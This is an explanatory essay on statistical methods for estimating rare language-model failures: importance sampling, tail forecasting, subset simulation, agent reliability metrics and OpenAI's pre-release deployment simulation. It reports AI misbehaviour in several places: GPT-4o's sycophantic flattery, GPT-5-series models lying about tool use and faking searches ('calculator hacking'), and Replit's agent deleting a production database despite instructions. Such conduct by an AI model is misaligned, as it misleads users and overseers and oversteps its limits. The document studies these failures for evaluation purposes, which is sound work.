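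Judge error matters most for the rarest failures. If the judge's false-positive rate is one in 10,000, a request that fails once in 1,000 tries will produce about ten real failures and one false alarm in 10,000 answers. A request that fails once in 100,000 tries will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure, and collecting more answers won't improve that ratio. Angell and colleagues' main finding, that many requests have small but real failure probabilities, is probably right, especially for the Llama models, but the exact percentages are much less certain. Someone could narrow them down with little work by reading the flagged answers to requests where the judge flagged only one or two in 10,000.

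### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it yields on average only one failure when the failure probability is one in 10,000. *Importance sampling* estimates a rare event by sampling where it is common and reweighting each sample to undo the bias. Here the samples come from a second model, made more likely to fail than the one under test. For a request c, the estimate is

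p̂(c) = (1/k) × Σ [ p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c) ] × h(xᵢ),

where x₁ to x_k are k answers from the second model, p(xᵢ | c) is the probability that the tested model would give answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ | c) is the same probability for the second model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the second model gives too often gets a proportionally smaller weight. On average the q in the denominator cancels the effect of sampling from q, which leaves the tested model's own failure probability.

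For example, suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 answers and the second model fails on 20% of them, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely from the second model as it is from the tested model. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. A thousand answers from the second model contain about 200 failures, so the estimated failure rate of the tested model is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand answers from the tested model would probably contain no failures.

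Real weights vary from answer to answer, which can make the estimate unreliable. If the tested model tends to fail in a way that the second model rarely does, those failures seldom appear in the sample but get very large weights when they do. The estimate is then usually too low and occasionally far too high, like the average loss in the earlier example with a rare loss of 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for the second model that gave the most stable estimates.

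They report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on 20 ordinary questions for each of two other failures, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear, and its advantage was greater for the rarer one.

The comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no failures in 10,000 direct samples, so the comparison only covers probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. The paper also reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which would take hundreds of billions of answers to confirm by direct sampling. Even at one in 1,000, the direct estimate is imprecise, since ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with true rates from about 0.05%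 to 0.18%. Both methods used the same judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge was accurate.

The method also requires access to the tested model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed commercial model.

### Extrapolating to requests nobody has tested

Knowing the failure probability of every request in a test still leaves the requests that aren't in it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst query would be in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method begins with an estimate of the failure probability p of each test query and converts it into a score:

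ψ = −log(−log p).

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero. Next they take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top one in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top one in 100. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries with a score above ψ, they fit a straight line to those ten points:

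log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The choice of a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line at high enough scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that shape here, but it remains an assumption.

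For a deployment of n queries, extending the line to the value that one in n queries exceeds (S = 1/n) gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, where a is negative. Converting this back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst query, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose, for illustration, that the top one in 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the scores fall on a straight line, it keeps shrinking by this factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

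| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

If the worst query in a test fails once in 1,000 tries, the developer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 50. This forecast is sensitive to the few test queries with the highest failure rates. If the worst one had failed 0.05% of the time instead of 0.1%, the forecast would fall from 2.1% to about 0.6%. Fitting the line to ten points rather than two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between test sets still affect it.

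Researchers tested the method by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of those queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give a developer false confidence. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the line fit tends to overestimate the risk.

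The log-normal fit does badly because its shape is largely determined by the many ordinary queries, which carry little information about the worst ones. The difference between the two fits was greater when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a failure probability that no test query had reached. The log-normal forecasts were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, while the line fit's forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

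The accuracy figures for the worst query also average over forecasts that vary widely in accuracy. The line fit's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Those 28% would account for at least 58% of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new forecast will be one of them.

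Larger tests improved the forecasts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, but it doesn't mention the 72% figure.

Most of these experiments also measured only the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Jones and colleagues used this measure because sampling thousands of answers to each of 100,000 queries would have taken too much computation. A model can word the same information in countless other ways, so this probability is much lower than the probability that it gives the information at all. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled repeatedly and checked the answers for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed one half were right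 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling instead of the fixed sentence, and Angell and colleagues later did so.

The worst query is not always the main concern. If a deployment receives n queries and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

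### Subset simulation and formal bounds

A method called RareTrap, from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs neither access to a model's weights nor a fitted line. It uses *subset simulation*, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(severe given the last level).

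The researchers applied the method to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still produced at least 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts at that level. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens. One more round raised the threshold to 8,118, and about a third of the answers at that level reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. It took 3,700 answers, and sampling that many directly would have produced only one or two that reached 20,000 tokens.

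Counting tokens rules out judge error, but RareTrap has not yet been shown to work on harmful content. Its prompts are artificial strings assembled from the vocabulary of a separate language model. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model for this step, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They advise treating the results as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

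The methods described so far all give estimates that could be wrong by an unknown amount. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the failure probability that holds with certainty for one fixed prompt and one fixed judge. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the total probability of a harmful answer, however many the search missed.

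In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Direct sampling found no failures, so its lower bound on the failure probability was zero. With the same budget of about 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. The upper bound, which still came from direct sampling, was about 5%, so the true value could lie anywhere in a range of five orders of magnitude.

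A positive lower bound proves that a model can fail on a prompt. A developer who wants to show that failures are rare needs a low upper bound, which the new method doesn't help establish. The proof also depends on how the judge defines harm. Most of the experiments used a short list of forbidden words, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as a proven failure.

### More queries from the same distribution

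Each of these results applies to a stated distribution of inputs. The result from Nazeri and colleagues covers a single prompt, and they leave distributions of prompts to later research. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the risk from unseen queries, but they tested their forecasts by randomly dividing one set of 7,725 reworded requests into a test part and a deployment part. The unseen queries were therefore new wordings from the same source, probably often of the same requests.

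Jones and colleagues say that their forecasts assume test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it as it becomes more capable. Replaying real conversations before release brings the test closer to actual use, but it can include only the kinds of conversation people have already had.

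This kind of extrapolation assumes that conditions stay the same, which is not true in a regime change. Suppose the earlier model, which fails about ten times in ten million requests, gets that many requests a day. A new feature then attracts a new kind of request that makes up only 0.1% of traffic but fails 1% of the time, adding 100 failures a day. Before the launch, a developer would have expected about ten failures a day, whether they sampled 10,000 answers to each old request, used importance sampling, or fitted a line to the ten worst requests. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously from live traffic, which would pick up the new requests, but only after people had started sending them.

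## Benchmark averages and repeated agent runs

Tests of ability have the same weakness as refusal tests. Testers usually ask a model each question once and publish the percentage it answers correctly. One model can fail the same few questions every time, while another with the same score fails occasionally on any of them. A model with a higher average score can also do worse than another on a large part of the data.

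### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures on maths problems that language models almost always solve. (Five nines means 99.999% accuracy.) The researchers built nine templates from word problems like those in GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions, and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 questions per template. Three small models answered each question many times. The researchers took a majority vote over up to 16 or 24 answers and counted a failure if the vote was wrong or tied.

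In the leading cases, one value of one parameter accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures on a template.

| Model | Problem | Value behind most failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mixing sugar and water | One cup of water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | Coloured juggling balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Areas of fruit | An area of 35 | 81% |

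The mistakes were also much the same each time. Qwen converted cups into teaspoons when the problem only needed the ratio, gpt-oss worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong.

An average over the whole template is a poor guide for a user who needs a value that often causes failures. If a value appears in 5% of questions and accounts for 82% of failures, the failure rate on those questions is 0.82 / 0.05, or about 16 times the average. If that value is a denominator of 7, a teacher who sets a worksheet on sevenths could face the higher rate throughout.

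These were the most extreme cases. For each pair of model and template, Kim and colleagues also measured how unevenly the failures were spread over each parameter's values, as the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. By their own figures, the most uneven parameter reached 0.9 in only 6 of the 17 pairs, although they write that it did in most. It was above 0.5 in 14 pairs, so clustering was common, though often weaker than in the table.

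Voting produces some of the clustering. Suppose a model's wrong answers to a question are always the same. If it gets the question wrong 10% of the time, a vote of 16 answers fails only about once in 16,000 tries. If it gets the question wrong 70% of the time, the vote fails 97% of the time. Voting therefore removes nearly all the occasional errors and leaves errors on questions the model usually gets wrong. Someone who takes the model's first answer would probably see more failures, spread over more questions.

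#### A sampler that learns where to look

Random sampling is a slow way to find failures this rare, so the researchers used the *cross-entropy method*, which gradually shifts the sampling towards inputs that fail. The sampler first chooses each parameter's values equally often. After each round of questions, it calculates how common each value is among the questions the model failed, correcting for any values it had oversampled. It then moves each value's sampling probability a tenth of the way towards that frequency. The researchers ran ten rounds.

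For example, suppose a parameter has 20 values and one of them causes 80% of the failures. The sampler initially picks that value 5% of the time. That share rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5% after one round and to about 54% after ten.

The failure rate among these questions is much higher than across the whole template, so the last step is to reweight the failures by importance sampling, as in the refusal tests. Kim and colleagues also drew between 10% and 50% of the final questions evenly from the whole template. When 10% are drawn this way, no failure can get a weight above 10, which helps keep the estimate stable.

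The sampler's advantage over random sampling depended heavily on how concentrated the failures were. For Gemini on the fruit problem, the sampler needed 156 times fewer questions for an equally precise estimate, but only with votes of 16 answers. With votes of eight it needed 2.75 times fewer, and with votes of four there was almost no reduction. The sampler also did not reduce the number of questions on a template where Gemini failed 2.59% of the time and its failures were spread widely. Because it adjusts each parameter separately, it is also less efficient when failures depend on particular combinations of values.

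With precise estimates, the researchers could tell apart models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one template, about fish, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of questions, Gemini on 0.0328% and Qwen on 0.0614%. A test of 1,000 questions would be expected to show less than one failure from each. Over a million questions, Qwen would fail about 614 times and gpt-oss about 254, a ratio of 2.4.

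I would not carry these numbers over to large models or to safety.

Kim and colleagues tested only small models on school maths, because larger ones would have cost too much. They also reused a stored pool of answers instead of generating new ones for each estimate, and checked the estimates against the same pool. The method needs a template with its parameters already listed, and real requests don't come with one. They note that OpenAI reported a 99.9441% rate of answers without violations for GPT-5.2 Thinking on an internal safety benchmark, which leaves more than 500 violations per million queries. That rate doesn't show whether the violations cluster as tightly as the maths failures.

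### The same success rate from different agents

Agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and databases, can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both a score of about 90%.

Two measures separate them. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, then

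pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ.

| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 (at least one success in eight) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Pass^8 (eight successes in eight) | 43% | 90% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with a mean success rate of 90% has a pass^8 somewhere between 43% and 90%.

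The gap appears only when the same task is repeated. Given eight different tasks picked at random, each agent would complete all eight about 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. So pass^k matters most for jobs that recur, such as the same refund request from many customers. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the result and try again, such as code with a good set of tests. It is also the natural measure for an attacker. The refusal tests described earlier reported the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, which is pass@10,000 with a harmful answer counted as success.

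Estimating either measure takes repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is the chance that two different runs picked at random from those five both succeeded, which is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. Squaring the success rate gives a biased estimate of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Five runs can't give an unbiased estimate of pass^8, because there are no sets of eight runs to count.

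### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running each model five times on every task. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. When the faulty tasks were included, agents lost marks for correct work and looked more overconfident than they were.

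The paper's twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- **Consistency** (four metrics) covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** (three) compares accuracy before and after the researchers reword the instructions, inject faults such as failed tool calls, or change the format of the data.
- **Predictability** (three) covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
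- **Safety** (two) covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and minimal on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with injected faults, but some lost considerable accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

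The comparison of trends is not entirely clear-cut, because two ninths of the overall reliability score comes from faults and format changes, where most models were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. The low outcome consistency is better evidence, because it had plenty of room to rise.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if all its runs have the same result, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 1, and the one that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a true score of 0.64. With only five runs, chance raises the measured score. An agent that succeeded on half its runs at random would score 0.20 on average, although its true score is 0. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, and the researchers think this is why some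 models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

The robustness metrics can also miss changes in which tasks an agent fails. Each metric is a ratio of two average accuracies, so if rewording the instructions makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is 1 and the agent appears perfectly robust.

#### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves safety out so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. The researchers give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

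The paper's own safety formula, 1 minus probability times severity, shows the problem even more clearly. If the worst violations have a severity of 1, the agent in the example would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.90 on each of the other three groups, adding safety to the average would raise its overall score from 0.90 to about 0.92. The researchers therefore recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, although they plan to look for a sound way to include it in the overall score.

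Rare violations remain hard to find even when safety is reported separately. If an agent broke no rules on the 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks where it breaks a rule would still be about 11%. Running each task five times helps less than it seems to, because runs of the same task are likely to go wrong in the same way. The severity scores are also fairly lenient. A language model rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions call scores of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers count these scores as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations.

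The paper relates its metrics to three real incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. It concludes that testing could have revealed each weakness before release. That may be right, but the relevant test is easier to pick once the failure is known.

#### Two objections

At the same accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to fix or work around than one that fails unpredictably. One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this for perfect agents but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

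The objection is partly right well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with 60% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.04, but the minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The remaining inconsistency matters more when a task is repeated often. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs of one task without a failure.

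The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. The paper responds that users can reweight or drop metrics. This is reasonable for someone choosing a tool, but it means two organisations can publish "overall reliability" scores that aren't comparable. The paper also suggests that reliability requirements should depend on how much an agent does alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

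### Rankings that reverse on part of the data

An average can also mislead someone choosing between models. Suppose model A scores 80% at the hospitals that supplied its training data, and model B scores 70%. At a new hospital, A scores 70% on three quarters of the patients and B scores 72%. On the remaining quarter, A scores 90% and B scores 70%. A's overall score is higher, 75% to 71.5%, even though B is more accurate on the larger group.

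In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in standard benchmarks. Earlier studies had found that models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on data from new sources too. Many researchers took this to mean that models seldom rely on *spurious correlations*, which are shortcuts that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere, such as recognising an animal partly by the daylight in the photographs.

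The MIT team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and tested each on familiar and new data. They used an optimisation method to search the new data for a subset on which the relationship reversed, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal. The table shows the largest such subset for each dataset and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

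| New data | Correlation on all of it | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
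| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The paper rounds the chest X-ray figure to 75%, the number used in news coverage. According to the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The table supports a weaker claim, because a correlation of −0.46 means that better models tended to do worse on the subset, with many exceptions, and doesn't measure how much worse. In two of the seven rows the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal there depends on a few unusual models.

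#### Does choosing the subset afterwards exaggerate the effect?

The researchers chose each subset because it showed a reversal, which would normally be a good reason to distrust the result. A search through 71,433 X-rays could find thousands that weaker models got right by luck.

Luck of that kind would not carry over to other models, so the researchers used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. In a stricter test on the X-rays, the models used for the search and those used for the check came from different architecture families. The correlation changed in strength but was still reversed. Random subsets of similar size kept the usual positive correlation. The reversed subsets are therefore probably real features of these datasets, at least where both correlations in the table are clearly negative.

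The held-out models were tested on the same images that the search had selected, so the results don't show what share of patients at a third hospital would fall into such a subset. The search also looks for the largest subset that still passes the threshold, and it can pad that subset with uninformative cases. Suppose better models do worse on 10,000 images, and someone adds 30,000 images that every model gets right. Each model's accuracy goes up, but their order stays the same, so the rank correlation doesn't change and the "reversed" subset becomes four times as large. The X-ray results are consistent with this kind of padding, since the correlation was −0.99 on a subset of 10,000 images, −0.46 on 55,000 and −0.02 on 60,000. The true share of patients for whom a better model does worse could therefore be much smaller than the 75% figure.

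Researchers could test this more directly by learning to recognise the reversed group from half of the patients and then looking for the reversal in the other half. That may be hard. In one selected X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the new images. The difference is statistically significant but far too small for a doctor to use it to identify which patients to worry about. For the tumour slides, the researchers had too little information about the patients to describe the subsets.

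In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, a more careful claim than the "is often" of an earlier version. The reversal disappeared when they tested general-purpose image-and-text models without training them on these datasets. Correlations on the selected subsets were then between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, since both kinds of data may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

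## Predicting how a new model's failure rates will change

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

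OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching an update. Results on its standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered users with harmful intentions. It released the update because users reacted well, a decision it later described as wrong. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI's process produced hundreds of signals, so the good results outnumbered the concerns of a few testers.

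Some of those numbers had the same bias as the update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B tests used the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on those tests.

Breaking the results down further would not have helped much, since none of the tests measured sycophancy. A release like this can be a regime change even if people keep asking the same things, because the old model's failure rates may not hold for the new one.

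### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate a new model's failure rates before release, called *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
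2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as predictions.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the rates.

For example, if the new model gives 30 harassing answers in 200,000 replays, the predicted rate is 15 per 100,000. With random sampling, each kind of conversation appears about as often as it does in real use.

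The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

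The main test was GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The second set came after the release, but the researchers had not yet looked at the real results.

### The split result for GPT-5.4

The simplest competing forecast is the *persistence baseline*, which reuses the last observed value. Here it predicts that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

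| Category | GPT-5.2, observed (persistence baseline) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers compared the two forecasts by *log loss*. For a predicted rate p and an observed rate r, it is

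loss = −[r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)],

which is lowest when p equals r. The simulation had a lower loss than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. That gave no support to the researchers' main hypothesis, that the simulation would do better on average.

They also measured each error as a ratio, so that predicting half the true rate and predicting double both count as a twofold error. By this measure, the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the baseline can't be close in the first group.

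Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about 81% of the total absolute difference in loss between the two forecasts. The simulation did much worse than the baseline on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences nearly cancel. Its bad forecast for calculator hacking then made its average loss worse than the baseline's. A perfect forecast for that category alone would have made the simulation's average loss slightly better than the baseline's.

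The average was just as sensitive to a copying error. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. The simulation had the lower average loss with the wrong figure, and the baseline had the lower average loss with the correct one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Log loss also gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour, however serious the rare kind is. The observed rate of extremist content was 4.6, while the simulation forecast 1.3 and the baseline 0.9. The simulation was closer, but this advantage counted only about a seventieth as much as its disadvantage on fabricated facts. If errors are measured as ratios and all categories count equally, the two forecasts are almost equally accurate, with geometric mean errors of about 1.75 times for the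 simulation and 1.8 times for the baseline.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and observed rates across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the persistence baseline.

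#### The largest miss

*Calculator hacking* means that a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the baseline was too low by a factor of about three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was only a factor of 1.5, which does not reveal a miss this large. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

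The simulation also predicted a small fall in emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model, but the rate rose about two and a half times. This category is among the closest of the 20 to what went wrong with GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the simulation would have given OpenAI adequate warning in 2025.

#### Comparison with difficult prompts

The simulation looked better when compared with the tests that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. These tests use real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past and cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three releases, failure rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the existing tests predicted 7.

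Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts came from extremism. No model gave an extremist answer to any of those prompts, so the test showed no change, while the rate in real use rose 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5, then rose nearly 6-fold. These rates were low, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000, so the ratios are uncertain. A test result can also move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Both results can be correct, because a model can get worse on a few hard requests while getting better on the many ordinary ones.

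In six of nine categories, the simulation predicted the size of GPT-5.4's failure rates more accurately than forecasts based on the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they had to correct the competing forecasts after seeing the results.

### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people send the new model different prompts. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 replay some of its own conversations as well as those of GPT-5.2. This gives

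observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay of new prompts) × (replay of new prompts / replay of old prompts).

The first factor on the right holds the model and the kind of prompts fixed, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second holds the model and the environment fixed, so it isolates the effect of the change in prompts. Suppose the forecast from old prompts is 10, the replay of new prompts gives 12, and the observed rate is 30. The change in prompts then explains a factor of 1.2 and the environment a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the full error of 3. The two effects can also cancel. If the forecast is still 10 but the replay gives 20 and the observed rate is 10, the forecast is exactly right only because the change in prompts doubles the rate and the environment halves it.

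Flaws in the environment were the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating the replayed answers with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a developer can improve a test environment but can't control what people ask. However, GPT-5.4 did much the same job as GPT-5.2, so users had little reason to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

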